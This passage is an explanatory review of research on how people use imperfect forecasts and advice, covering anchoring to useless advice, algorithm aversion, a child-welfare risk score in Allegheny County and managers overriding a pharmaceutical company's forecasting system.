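Davison and colleagues also discuss oil rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, which companies evacuate at even a slight chance of a hurricane because failing to evacuate before one hits would be far worse than evacuating unnecessarily. The road manager is in the same position when gritting is very cheap. A forecast is useful here only if it can make companies confident enough not to evacuate, and a modest improvement in accuracy won't do that.

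More accurate forecasts can benefit some companies and hurt others. A study for ARENA, Australia's renewable energy agency, modelled a power system with wind forecast errors at their present size, doubled, halved and removed. Larger errors raised total costs and the risk of shortages, and reduced the returns to wind farms. But they significantly increased the returns to thermal power plants and energy storage, which the system needs more when wind output is harder to predict.

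### Where the argument fails

All this assumes that the operator knows roughly how large the errors are, and she may not. For numerical estimates, moderate misjudgments do little harm. If the true correlation between the planner's errors and the tool's is 0.6, then after 20 weeks of records she might easily estimate it at 0.46 or 0.74. The formula would then give the tool a weight of 0.17 or −0.11 instead of 0.07, and her error would be 10.0 or 10.2, compared with 10 if she ignored the tool. Relying heavily on a tool she has misjudged is more dangerous. If its error is 30 and she thinks it is 15, giving it a weight of 0.31 raises her error from 10 to 11.5, even if the errors are independent.

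Simple averages of forecasts are often more accurate than combinations that use theoretically optimal weights, which Wang and colleagues call the forecast combination puzzle. Noise in estimated weights also helps to explain this puzzle, since a simple average doesn't require estimating any weights. But an average is a bad choice when one source is much worse than the other or mostly repeats it, as the planner's table shows.

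A tool that forecasts rare events is harder to judge from experience. In 100 nights the road manager will see ice about five times. At its current false alarm rate, the tool is worth using if it catches more than 21% of icy nights. But a tool that catches 60% of them in the long run still has a 9% chance of catching at most one of those five, and she would then reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was useless.

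Byun and Wilder consider an operator who has no idea how accurate the tool is. She is sure to gain from giving it a little weight if she can safely assume that its forecasts rise at least somewhat with the outcome and that its errors have no positive correlation with her own. Otherwise, the guarantee depends on how noisy her own estimates are. The largest covariance she thinks possible between the tool's errors and hers must be smaller than the product of two numbers, the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the tool's forecasts and the outcome, and the share of the variance in her own estimates that is noise. An expert whose estimates contain little noise will rarely meet this condition. She may still gain from the tool, but she can't be sure in advance.

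The calculation also fails if the tool's errors cluster in the costly cases. Suppose ice costs 40 on ten of the road manager's 50 icy nights, because they fall before busy mornings, and 2.5 on the other 40. The average loss is still 10. But if the 20 nights the tool misses include all ten of the expensive ones, following it costs 0.55 a night, more than never gritting. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed, so she couldn't detect the problem from its usual scores. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* models this kind of problem for cities, with losses that compound and users who trust the forecast less after repeated false alarms. The estimated value of a forecast depended heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

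The cost-loss model also judges a policy by its average result, which is a problem when losses are this large. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, point out that the standard measure of forecast value covers only yes-or-no choices by people who are indifferent to risk. A company that one bad night could ruin should pay for more protection than would be best on average. Davison and colleagues add that regulation can push operators to plan for the worst case even when no lives are at stake, and that these operators benefit less from imperfect forecasts.

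Finally, conditions change. If the supplier fixes a tool that ran 20% too high and doesn't tell the planner, she will go on dividing by 1.2 and her forecasts will be 17% too low. Wang and colleagues also discuss cases in which the best model fails badly after a sudden change and one that had seemed to add nothing overtakes it. These are reasons to keep a little weight on a mediocre tool that works differently from the main one, and to check the record again after any update.

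### An experiment with a deliberately poor assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether bad forecasting advice could still help (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December and the exchange rate of the rouble, and analysed the results for 991 of them. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot instructed not to give forecasts.

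When the researchers asked the poor assistant for forecasts directly, its answers were 13% to 471% too high, and further off than the good assistant's on every question. Yet people who used the poor assistant had an average error 28% below the control group's, compared with 24% below for people who used the good one. The difference between the two groups of users could easily be due to chance.

One question, which asked for the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have given something like the price of a bitcoin instead. The poor assistant's users gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, but the poor assistant reduced the error with or without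 it.

An inaccurate forecast can still help someone whose own guess would be much worse. Someone who has no idea how many planes are in the air might be wrong by a factor of ten, so a forecast that is 46% too high is a great improvement. The poor assistant made an error of this size on the flights question, and its users did far better there than the control group. They did somewhat worse than the control group on the rouble question, where anyone could look up the current rate. Their median forecast was also less accurate when the Bitcoin question is excluded, with an average error of 0.28 against 0.15 in the control group (in standardised units). Taking the median partly cancels individual mistakes, but it doesn't remove a mistake that everyone takes from the same assistant.

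The experiment can't show that a poor assistant is better than none, because every participant had a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it unlikely that their assistants did harm overall. They also didn't study people who knew their assistant was bad.

There seems to be no direct replication. The nearest later study, a small pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), did include people without AI. In its main study, 78 people in teams of three answered forecasting questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and 14 of the 26 teams could use one of four language models. Lower scores were better, and answering 50% every time would score 25. People without AI averaged 14.7 and the models alone 5.5. The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than those without, but their scores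 varied widely with how they used it. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the model averaged 3.8, the 24 who mostly adopted its answers averaged 10.4, and the nine who used it to check a guess they had already made averaged 31.7.

Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards by how they had worked, so the way they used the AI may not have caused the differences. The models were also much more accurate than the people using them. This is now common. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that AI has been outperforming people at forecasting geopolitical events, among other things. If the planner's error were 15 and the tool's 10, and the errors were independent, the weight on the tool under the same formula would be 0.69.

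## Why do people follow poor advice more than they intend to?

People who have worked out how much weight a forecast deserves don't necessarily give it that weight. A stock planner may decide that a tool is worthless, glance at its high forecast anyway, and settle on a higher figure than she would have chosen without seeing it. Psychologists have produced this effect in the laboratory with advice that participants had no good reason to use.

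### Advice that people were told was useless

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran four experiments in which people estimated quantities and could revise their estimates after seeing advice. The researchers described some of the advice to them as useless. People still systematically moved their estimates towards this advice, when they should have kept their first ones.

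Participants might have followed the useless advice on purpose. A participant could suspect that the researchers had a reason for showing her a number, and give it a little weight to be safe. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for how much people meant to use the advice. If someone intends to give a number a weight of 0.05 but moves 0.15 of the way towards it, her intention explains only a third of the movement. In the experiments, people still moved towards useless advice after this correction.

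Schultze and colleagues attribute the remainder to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) describes Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

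Schultze and colleagues also found that how far anchoring moved people toward the advice didn't depend on the advice's quality. Deliberate use should depend on quality, since people have more reason to use good advice. A person's reliance on a forecast therefore seems to combine the weight she chooses to give it with an anchoring effect she doesn't control. When she learns that the tool is poor, she can reduce that weight, but the anchoring effect remains.

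The measure of intention is the weak point, because it relies on people knowing what they intend and being willing to admit it. Some may not like to say that they plan to use a number they have just been told is useless, in which case part of the "unintended" movement would be deliberate. Hütter and Fiedler took a different approach in the four experiments of *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presenting the same information to some people as advice and to others as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their judgments. People's confidence was related to how much they used the advice, but not to how far they moved towards an anchor. Hütter and Fiedler take this as a sign that people didn't consider the anchors informative.

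Useless advice probably has only a small influence on people. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that in earlier studies, people moved almost 50% of the way towards perfect advice, about 30% towards average advice and about 10% towards persistently bad advice. Ideally, they would move all the way towards perfect advice and ignore useless advice, so these figures show that people can use advice both too little and too much. They do distinguish between good and bad advice, but only about half as sharply as they should.

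This fits broader evidence that people usually give advice too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 346 results from 53 articles and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39%, below the 50% that the paper considers rational. But 50% is right only when the adviser is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes. If a tool is much less accurate than its user, 39% could be far too much.

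A 10% pull towards a tool that is poor but not badly biased does little harm. If the planner's own error is 10 units, and her errors and the tool's are independent and unbiased, a weight of 0.1 on the tool improves her forecast unless the tool's error is above about 44 units. A badly biased tool does more harm because it shifts all her estimates in the same direction.

### How a rejected number gets into an estimate

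One explanation of anchoring is that people start from a number they have seen, the anchor, and adjust away from it but stop too soon. Another is that the anchor changes what comes to mind. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, suggest that an anchor makes people think more about the features it shares with the thing they are judging, and less about the features that differ. For example, a planner who sees a forecast of 140 might wonder whether sales could be that high, and remember the promotion and the warm weekend. She then rejects the forecast because the tool is poor, but the promotion and the weekend are real, and they stay in her mind when she makes her own estimate.

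An earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (Schultze, 2010), gives a similar explanation. Participants were given numbers described to them as randomly generated by a computer, with no validity, but did not discount them completely. Schultze attributes this partly to the way people test whether a number could be right, which brings supporting knowledge to mind, and partly to people misjudging the numbers' validity. Participants who misjudged it would have been following a mistaken belief, and better information about the numbers might have helped them. It would do less for someone who already knows that a number is worthless and moves towards it anyway.

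People may also use bad advice out of politeness. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) discusses Harvey and Fischer's suggestion that people give advice a token weight so that the adviser will be willing to help again. This could matter when a colleague prepares the forecast, but it can't easily explain why people moved their estimates towards random numbers, where there was no adviser to offend.

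If people don't notice a tool's influence on them, they will understate it when they describe how they use the tool. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports interviews with American judges about the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Some said they concentrated on the details of each case, but also that they looked at the score before deciding and often deferred to it. The paper cites earlier experiments by Green and Chen in which people tended to underestimate how much an algorithm's advice affected them. The interviews can't show whether the judges did too, because nobody knows what they would have decided without the score.

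### A bad record compared with no record

In the share-price experiment by Önkal and colleagues, students who had seen a source's bad record revised their own forecasts about as often as students who had seen a good one. But the size of their revisions was about the same as in a control group that had seen no record.

The students noticed the difference in quality. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent), they later rated the advice 4.53 after the good record, 3.18 after the bad one and 3.74 without a record. The advice shift, which counts movement away from the advice as negative, was 0.42 after the good record and 0.18 in both other groups. So students who considered the advice fairly poor still moved almost a fifth of the way towards it on average, as far as students who knew nothing about its source.

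The comparison with the control group can't show that a bad record has no effect on the influence of advice, because people who are told nothing about a source can still have an opinion of it. In a second experiment, with 93 students, Önkal and colleagues told one group that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst and another that it came from a taxi driver (taxi drivers in Turkey often talk about the economy). They didn't tell a third group the source. The weight of advice was 0.50 for the analyst, 0.43 for the unnamed source and 0.27 for the taxi driver, so the students treated the unnamed source almost like an expert.

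The two control groups also differed. Both forecast the same 12 shares with unlabelled advice and no record of its accuracy, but the advice shift was 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. That gap is almost as large as the one between the good and bad records. If the second control group had been the comparison in the first experiment, a bad record would seem to have cut the influence of the advice by more than half. Unlike the second control group, the first had watched the outcomes for 12 other shares before starting, which may have changed how they felt about their own forecasts. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since different students took part in the two experiments.

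The control group also cannot show what the students would have forecast without advice, or whether they moved too far towards the advice they received. The new advice had an average error of 9.10%, compared with 15% in the bad record, so moving towards it may have been a good idea.

Anchoring also explains only part of the result. After the bad record, the weight of advice was 0.42, much higher than the shift of 0.18. After the good record, the two measures were almost equal, at 0.44 and 0.42. They differ only when people move away from the advice, so some students seem to have moved their forecasts in the opposite direction after the bad record. A few extreme ratios, from cases where the first forecast was already close to the advice, could have exaggerated the gap.

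### Do professionals resist better?

Önkal and colleagues then combined the two kinds of information, showing people a good or bad record for either the analyst or the taxi driver. They ran this experiment first with 65 students and then with 82 professionals in banking, finance, defence, energy and IT who regularly gave or received financial advice. The table gives the average advice shift.

| Source of the advice | Students | Professionals |
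|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a good record | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst with a bad record | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver with a good record | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver with a bad record | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The source's record clearly affected how students used the advice, but its status had no significant effect. Professionals responded to both. Even after seeing the taxi driver miss by 15% on average, they moved a quarter of the way towards his advice. They also revised at least 79% of their forecasts in every group, while students who had seen a bad record revised fewer than half. Önkal and colleagues point to other studies in which professionals almost always adjust the forecasts they receive, so this may partly be a work habit.

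The averages in the table include only cases where the final forecast was between the first forecast and the advice, or equal to one of them. This leaves out anyone who moved away from the advice. It removes 28% of the professionals' cases but only about 11% of the students', so the professionals' averages may be more inflated. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that experience protects people from poor advice, but weaker evidence that experience makes them more vulnerable to it.

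### Is there a level of accuracy below which people stop?

If people responded to accuracy as sharply as they should, they would stop following a tool once it became too inaccurate. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, looked for that point in a simulated factory. Participants chose whether to pass or examine drinking glasses, with help from a monitor whose red light meant a glass was faulty. They used four monitors, for 30 glasses each. The first was always right, and the other three, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. After each decision, participants saw the glass and rated their trust in the monitor. The analysis covers 21 people.

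Trust followed accuracy closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust reached 1 for the perfect monitor and fell to 0.33 for the one that was 70% accurate. Reliance changed much less, and participants generally followed even the 70% monitor about nine times in ten. By the end, they followed it significantly less than the perfect monitor, but there was no significant difference between the 80% monitor and the perfect one. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold of acceptable accuracy is between 70% and 80%.

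The participants were right to follow the monitor even when they seemed to distrust it. They had no other information about the glasses, so a monitor that was right 70% of the time was much better than guessing. Someone who followed it on nine glasses out of ten, chosen at random, would expect to be right 66% of the time instead of 70%. The drop in reliance below the supposed threshold was therefore a mistake, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It was concentrated in 13 of the 21 participants, whose trust varied a lot with accuracy, while the other eight followed all the monitors about equally. With so few people and only four levels of accuracy, the experiment can't establish a general threshold, and people with useful information of their own should stop following a tool at a much higher level of accuracy.

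Wrong predictions can do more damage when people could have found the answer themselves. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same man, usually with a prediction from face-recognition software. In the first of three experiments, 94 participants, mostly students, judged 192 pairs. The software was right on about 93% of them. For one set of pairs, the researchers told participants that the software was 95% accurate; for another, they said it was 70% accurate; and for a third, they gave no accuracy figure. Participants judged a fourth set without the software.

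Participants performed 19.3% better when the software was right than when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they also did worse than their average without it. Telling them that the software was only 70% accurate didn't clearly protect them from its errors. They seemed somewhat more willing to accept wrong predictions when told it was 95% accurate, and to reject right ones when told it was 70% accurate, but no direct comparison between the two labels was statistically significant. In the third experiment, which also showed participants the software's similarity rating for the faces in half of the trials, performance was 29.2% lower when the software's prediction was wrong.

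These gaps probably overstate the software's influence, because pairs of faces that the software gets wrong may also be hard for people. A fairer comparison would use people's unaided judgments of the same pairs. The first experiment also included only 14 pairs with wrong predictions, and participants lost nothing by making mistakes.

Kokje and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann that is more relevant to intentions. Fysh and Bindemann told some participants to ignore the software's predictions and others to pay attention to them. Both groups were more accurate when the predictions were right, which suggests that people used them even when told not to. But some participants may have decided that the predictions were too useful to ignore, in which case they used them intentionally.

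### Why people also abandon good algorithms

Well-known research on "algorithm aversion" seems to contradict this. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term to describe how people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of that work, people relied too little on an algorithm even when they had seen it outperform them and had money at stake.

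The factory experiment offers a possible reason. In *User Trust Dynamics*, a separate analysis of what appears to be the same data, Yu, Conway and colleagues found that errors changed trust more than successes did. One error lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by only about 0.20. Each error mattered less as people gained experience, so a tool that fails in its first week may lose more trust than one that fails in its tenth.

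The way researchers ask the question may partly explain why people abandon algorithms in some experiments and drift towards useless numbers in others, a difference that a fall in trust doesn't explain. In some studies, people have to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and human ones, while in others they see a forecast as advice and can combine it with their own. A planner who thinks a tool is slightly worse than she is will reject it completely in the first kind of study. With the same opinion of the tool, she might sensibly give it a weight of 0.3 in the second kind. Anchoring is also more likely to affect her there, because she has the tool's number in front of her when she settles on a final figure.

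Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, tested whether this difference explains conflicting findings about outcome feedback. In some earlier studies, people predicted an outcome from several cues, such as a student's grades from test scores. They preferred algorithms when they received no feedback and human judgment when they did. Studies in which people extended a series of past values, such as weekly sales, found the opposite. But the first group of studies asked people to choose between sources, while the second let them take advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose in a task with past values, the conflict disappeared.

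That is good evidence that the method matters, but a full test would also let people take advice in a task with several cues, which none of the paper's four experiments seems to have done. In the second experiment, guidance about the accuracy of both sources could remove the effect of feedback. In the last two, people's choices also depended on how the researchers labelled the forecasts. So even if choosing and blending explain much of the conflict, they don't explain all the variation in how people treat algorithms.

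A later study by Dietvorst and colleagues also suggests that people object more to being unable to change an algorithm's forecasts than to using an algorithm. Collins reports that people were more likely to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them. In his analysis of the data, one group who chose the algorithm and made limited adjustments did about as well as the algorithm alone, and another did worse.

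People make both kinds of decision at work. A company chooses when it decides whether to renew a forecasting contract, while a planner blends when she looks at the forecast each morning and types in her own figure. She could vote to cancel the contract and still let the forecast influence her orders until the contract expires.

### When following advice is sensible

Collins objects to calling people biased for following AI advice that turns out to be wrong. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked people to predict whether students would pass a class. They told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that seemed to confirm it. In the second of two experiments, the AI's accuracy on the main task was only about 60%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people who didn't, which Rastogi and colleagues took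 as evidence of anchoring bias. But when it was right, people who saw its predictions did better. To avoid ever being misled, participants would have had to ignore a source they had good reason to believe.

A little anchoring may even be efficient. Collins cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that starting from an available number and adjusting it can be the best strategy when you account for the effort of thinking. Someone who wants to buy a four-bedroom house can reasonably start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room. She might get a slightly better estimate by starting from nothing, but it could take her much longer.

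Weight of advice can't distinguish between these explanations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54, and interprets this as moderate anchoring. But the doctors may have thought the AI was about as good at estimating risk as they were.

A better test would use a number that participants know is worthless. People who are only making sensible use of information should then ignore it. But participants must really believe the number is worthless, and some of Schultze's apparently didn't. The most convincing version would let them roll the dice that produce the number. It would also help to compare the weight people say they intend to give advice with the weight they actually give it. Someone who uses advice deliberately should come close to her intended weight, and should give less weight to worse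 sources. If she regularly exceeds her intended weight by the same amount whatever the source, anchoring is the better explanation.

If people anchor to save effort, they should do it less when they have more time or more to lose. Some evidence supports this. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people who had 25 seconds for each prediction disagreed with the AI's errors more often than people who had less time, though Collins notes that the result was barely significant. Kokje and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong predictions when there are incentives. Neither result shows that more time or incentives would eliminate anchoring.

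When people follow useless advice in experiments, it is hard to explain as good use of information. But the habit behind it may still be sensible overall. Most numbers on a planner's screen contain some information, so a planner who gives all of them a little weight will usually gain by it, though she will do slightly worse when a number is worthless. Collins also thinks the opposite mistake, giving good advice too little weight, is more common, because algorithms beat people at many statistical tasks and people who adjust the algorithms' forecasts often make them worse. A warning about anchoring could therefore do harm if it made people ignore a tool that was better than they were.

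### Doubting one's own estimate more

People may also rely on a tool they consider poor because they think even less of their own estimate. Lee and Moray's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994) is the classic source for this idea. Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could control it by hand or leave it to automation. As in Patton's experiments, their choice depended on how their trust in the automation compared with their self-confidence. According to Yu and colleagues, the study also found that people differed in how likely they were to use automation even when its error rate was the same.

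The same seems to be true of advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people's confidence in their first decision and their trust in the advice together predicted how much they followed it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people who knew nothing in particular about the adviser gave advice more weight for subjective or uncertain values than for objective or certain ones.

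This kind of reliance is intentional, and it can be right. It goes wrong when people misjudge their own ability. Suppose a new planner doubts a tool but follows it because she doubts herself more. Her estimates are better than the tool's, but she doesn't know it because she has never kept a record of them. Telling her the tool is inaccurate won't help, since she already thinks so. She needs to find out that she is more accurate than she believes.

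Anchoring and low self-confidence can also reinforce each other. A planner who isn't sure of her estimate has less reason to keep to it when she sees another number, and may see moving towards that number as a sensible compromise. Seeing the forecast can then make her overconfident. *Right, No Matter Why* cites research in which people became more confident in their final decision after receiving advice, whether or not they took it. A planner who sees a poor forecast and rejects it may therefore still order less safety stock than if she had never seen it.

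## What keeps employees using a forecasting tool they doubt?

Employees may follow a forecast they doubt because of the demands of their job, even if they have judged the forecast correctly and it hasn't swayed them. Their employer may require them to use the tool or hold them to account for departing from it, and other departments may be planning with the same figure. Employees may also have too many decisions to make, or no other information in time. An observer could easily mistake their reliance for a failure of judgement, and the resulting decisions may be just as bad as if it were.

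### A risk score in a child-welfare office

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to predict the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years, on a scale from 1 (low) to 20 (high). A call screener takes the report, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

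For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The tool had been in use for about five years, but most of these workers knew very little about how it worked. The county had deliberately told them little to stop them from manipulating the score through the information they entered. One supervisor had seen a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Workers also thought the tool overestimated risk for families with long records. For example, two parents in a custody dispute could raise their own score by repeatedly reporting each other.

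Screeners also doubted that the tool was predicting the right thing. It forecast whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but they wanted to know whether the child was safe now, so even a perfect forecast might not have helped them decide what to do that day. One screener added that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

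Some workers still followed the tool against their own judgement. A score of 18 or more meant a "mandatory" investigation unless a supervisor overrode it and explained why in writing. Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where analysts discussed how often scores were overridden. They didn't know whether there was a limit on overrides, but felt they had made too many in some months. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." The written explanations were also extra work. Some workers had stopped giving feedback because the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

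Most workers said the score played only a minor role in their decisions. One said they had never changed a recommendation because of it, but the researchers saw that worker switch from dismissing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The worker said, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the mandatory level. So the pressure may also have affected cases that the rule didn't cover.

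Other evidence shows staff often resisted the tool. A research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. It also describes a glitch in the tool's first year that made some scores wrong. Staff decisions during the glitch matched the correct scores, which staff couldn't see, better than the wrong ones on their screens. According to the news site Medical Xpress (2022), workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

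These findings don't contradict the interviews. The glitch and the override figure date from the tool's early years, and workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the tool less than they used to. But the researchers spoke to only 13 people in one office, so the interviews can't show how often staff gave in to pressure. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) describes similar pressure elsewhere, with employers pushing American child-welfare workers to use algorithms to standardise decisions.

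### Separating pressure from influence

A researcher could measure this pressure by asking a screener for three answers on each case: a private one before she sees the score, a private one afterwards, and her official recommendation. Suppose that, of 100 high-scoring cases, she privately favors investigating 40 before seeing the scores and 50 afterwards, but officially recommends investigating 70. The scores changed her own view of ten cases, and pressure accounts for the 20 added in her official recommendations. The ten aren't necessarily overreliance, because the scores may have contained information she didn't have. The method works only if she believes her private answers will stay private.

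Two further comparisons could show where the pressure comes from. Scores of 17 and 18 mean nearly the same risk, so a sudden jump in investigations between them would suggest that the rule is responsible. The jump could also come from the screen, which now replaces the highest scores with a "high-risk protocol" notice. To test the effect of being watched, the county could stop counting overrides for some randomly chosen teams and see whether they override more.

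### A company that misjudged its own reliance

In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) describe almost the opposite case, from a fifteen-year study of the British subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company. Managers there liked their forecasting system and believed they relied on it, but mostly replaced its forecasts with their own.

The company bought the system around 1997 and used it until 2015 to forecast monthly demand, mainly two months ahead. When the researchers first visited in 2004, one logistics manager called it "fairly extensively used." But the logistics managers often altered its automatic forecasts before anyone else saw them. They changed how many months of past sales the system used, or dragged the trend line with a mouse, until the forecast "looked right." Managers from several departments then adjusted these altered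 forecasts, known as baselines, at 17 monthly meetings, which took about 80 hours of their time in total. They called the final figures "System forecasts."

The company hadn't kept the original automatic forecasts, so Fildes and Goodwin estimated them using similar software. These estimates had a median error of 14.8%, compared with 14.5% for the logistics managers' baselines, so the logistics managers' changes had barely improved accuracy. At the meetings, managers adjusted 62.3% of the baselines, supposedly to reflect what they knew about the market.

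| Adjustment at the meeting | Share that improved the forecast | Average effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 46% | 10.7% larger |
| Downward | 59% | 20.1% smaller |
| All | 51.3% | 5.2% smaller |

Overall, the meetings made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but nearly half of the adjustments didn't help, and upward ones did harm on average. (The published breakdown contains 2,793 upward and downward adjustments, although managers reportedly adjusted only 2,034 forecasts. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the difference between the two directions.)

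Fildes and Goodwin give several reasons why individual managers overrode the system. Managers looked for a cause behind every movement in a sales graph, even though many movements were probably random. Marketing managers, as the experts on their products, found it hard to admit that they couldn't explain the sales. Being able to move the trend line may also have given managers a false sense of control. Sometimes they did have information the software lacked, such as an event that would affect sales. When the software missed such events, managers seem to have lost faith in its forecasts for ordinary months too.

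But these reasons don't explain why nobody changed the process, even during a company project to improve forecasting. Fildes and Goodwin argue that the process suited everyone involved. Product managers could show off their market knowledge and push forecasts in directions that helped them. Logistics managers could present baselines their colleagues found believable. Senior managers received forecasts that seemed to come from an advanced system. The software's supplier could sell a standard product and let customers adapt it by hand, which also made the software less likely to be blamed for errors. Nobody measured whether the adjustments helped, so nobody had figures to challenge them with.

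Change eventually came from the parent company, which set up a central forecasting team in 2011 and later moved all its regions to the same software. Managers could still adjust the forecasts afterwards. One manager who led the change estimated that average error had fallen by about seven percentage points, but had no data to support this.

This case gives a reason to doubt people's reports of how much they rely on a tool. In a survey, these managers would probably have said they relied on the system a lot, and a log of how often they opened it would have seemed to confirm this. Even a comparison of the baselines with the final forecasts would have missed many overrides. If the software predicted 100 units, a logistics manager changed this to 120 and the others at the meeting accepted 120, the company's records would show no override. The child-welfare worker made the opposite mistake by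 claiming that the score had no influence.

Hidden overrides happen in other companies too. In *Business forecasting methods*, Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 forecasting practitioners and consultants and found that people often changed a model's settings or the length of its data until it produced the forecast they wanted.

### A number that departments share

Senior managers at the pharmaceutical company insisted that everyone at the review meetings agree on the forecasts. An agreed forecast can be worth using even for someone who thinks it is wrong. Suppose the agreed figure is 100 units, but a packaging manager expects to sell 120. If the factory makes 100 and she orders packaging for 120, she wastes 20 packages even if she is right about demand. She should try to change the agreed figure, but plan for 100 if she fails.

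To find out whether she is only coordinating with others, a researcher could ask for her own estimate before the meeting and again in private afterwards. If she still says 120 but plans for 100, the forecast hasn't changed her mind. The researcher could also look at a decision that doesn't affect anyone else's plans, where she has no reason to use a number she doesn't believe.

The case study shows that the company wanted agreement, but it doesn't show how many managers privately rejected the agreed figures. Some employees who call a shared forecast inaccurate may distrust their coworkers' changes to it rather than the software. People told Goodwin and colleagues about forecasts that staff had raised to please senior managers, or kept low so that the sales department could beat them.

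### Too many decisions and too little time

For an earlier study, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), the same researchers collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies. They report that staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. But the four forecasters at a retailer adjusted only about 8%. They had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, which would leave about 22 seconds per forecast if each worked 40 hours. They may have accepted the other 92% because they had no time to look at them, whatever they thought of the software.

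Tiredness may have a similar effect. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but a company could test it by shuffling the order of the products. If people still accept more forecasts late in the meeting, the forecasts' quality isn't the reason.

One of the child-welfare workers also said they usually followed the score more "if you're in a hurry." Workload had a similar effect on the army aviators Ranes and colleagues studied.

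An employer could give some staff fewer cases and see whether they followed the tool less. But this alone wouldn't prove that workload was the cause, because extra time may also weaken anchoring. It would help to know what else the employees looked at. An employee who accepted a score without opening the family's file probably lacked the time or didn't think it worth the effort. If she read the file, reached a different view and then moved her judgment closer to the score, anchoring is more likely.

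Employees may also use a tool they doubt because they lack the time to use other sources. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners could look up the records it uses. But according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), those records contain hundreds of items, which makes them hard to use systematically. The county's review says staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information" (NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*). A screener might reasonably use a score she doubts if the realistic alternative is to ignore most of the file.

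The claim that there is no alternative needs checking, though. *If Everyone Thinks Everyone Else is Doing It That Way* (Möhrlen, 2017) reports a survey of the power industry in which 90% of respondents said they used several forecasts or providers. The survey had at most a few dozen participants, and several forecasts may share the same mistakes, but it still suggests that many companies can compare a doubtful forecast with another. The simplest test is to offer the operator an alternative early enough to use. If she knows it is better and is free to choose it, but keeps following the old forecast, the lack of alternatives wasn't her only reason.

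### When employers have good reason to limit overrides

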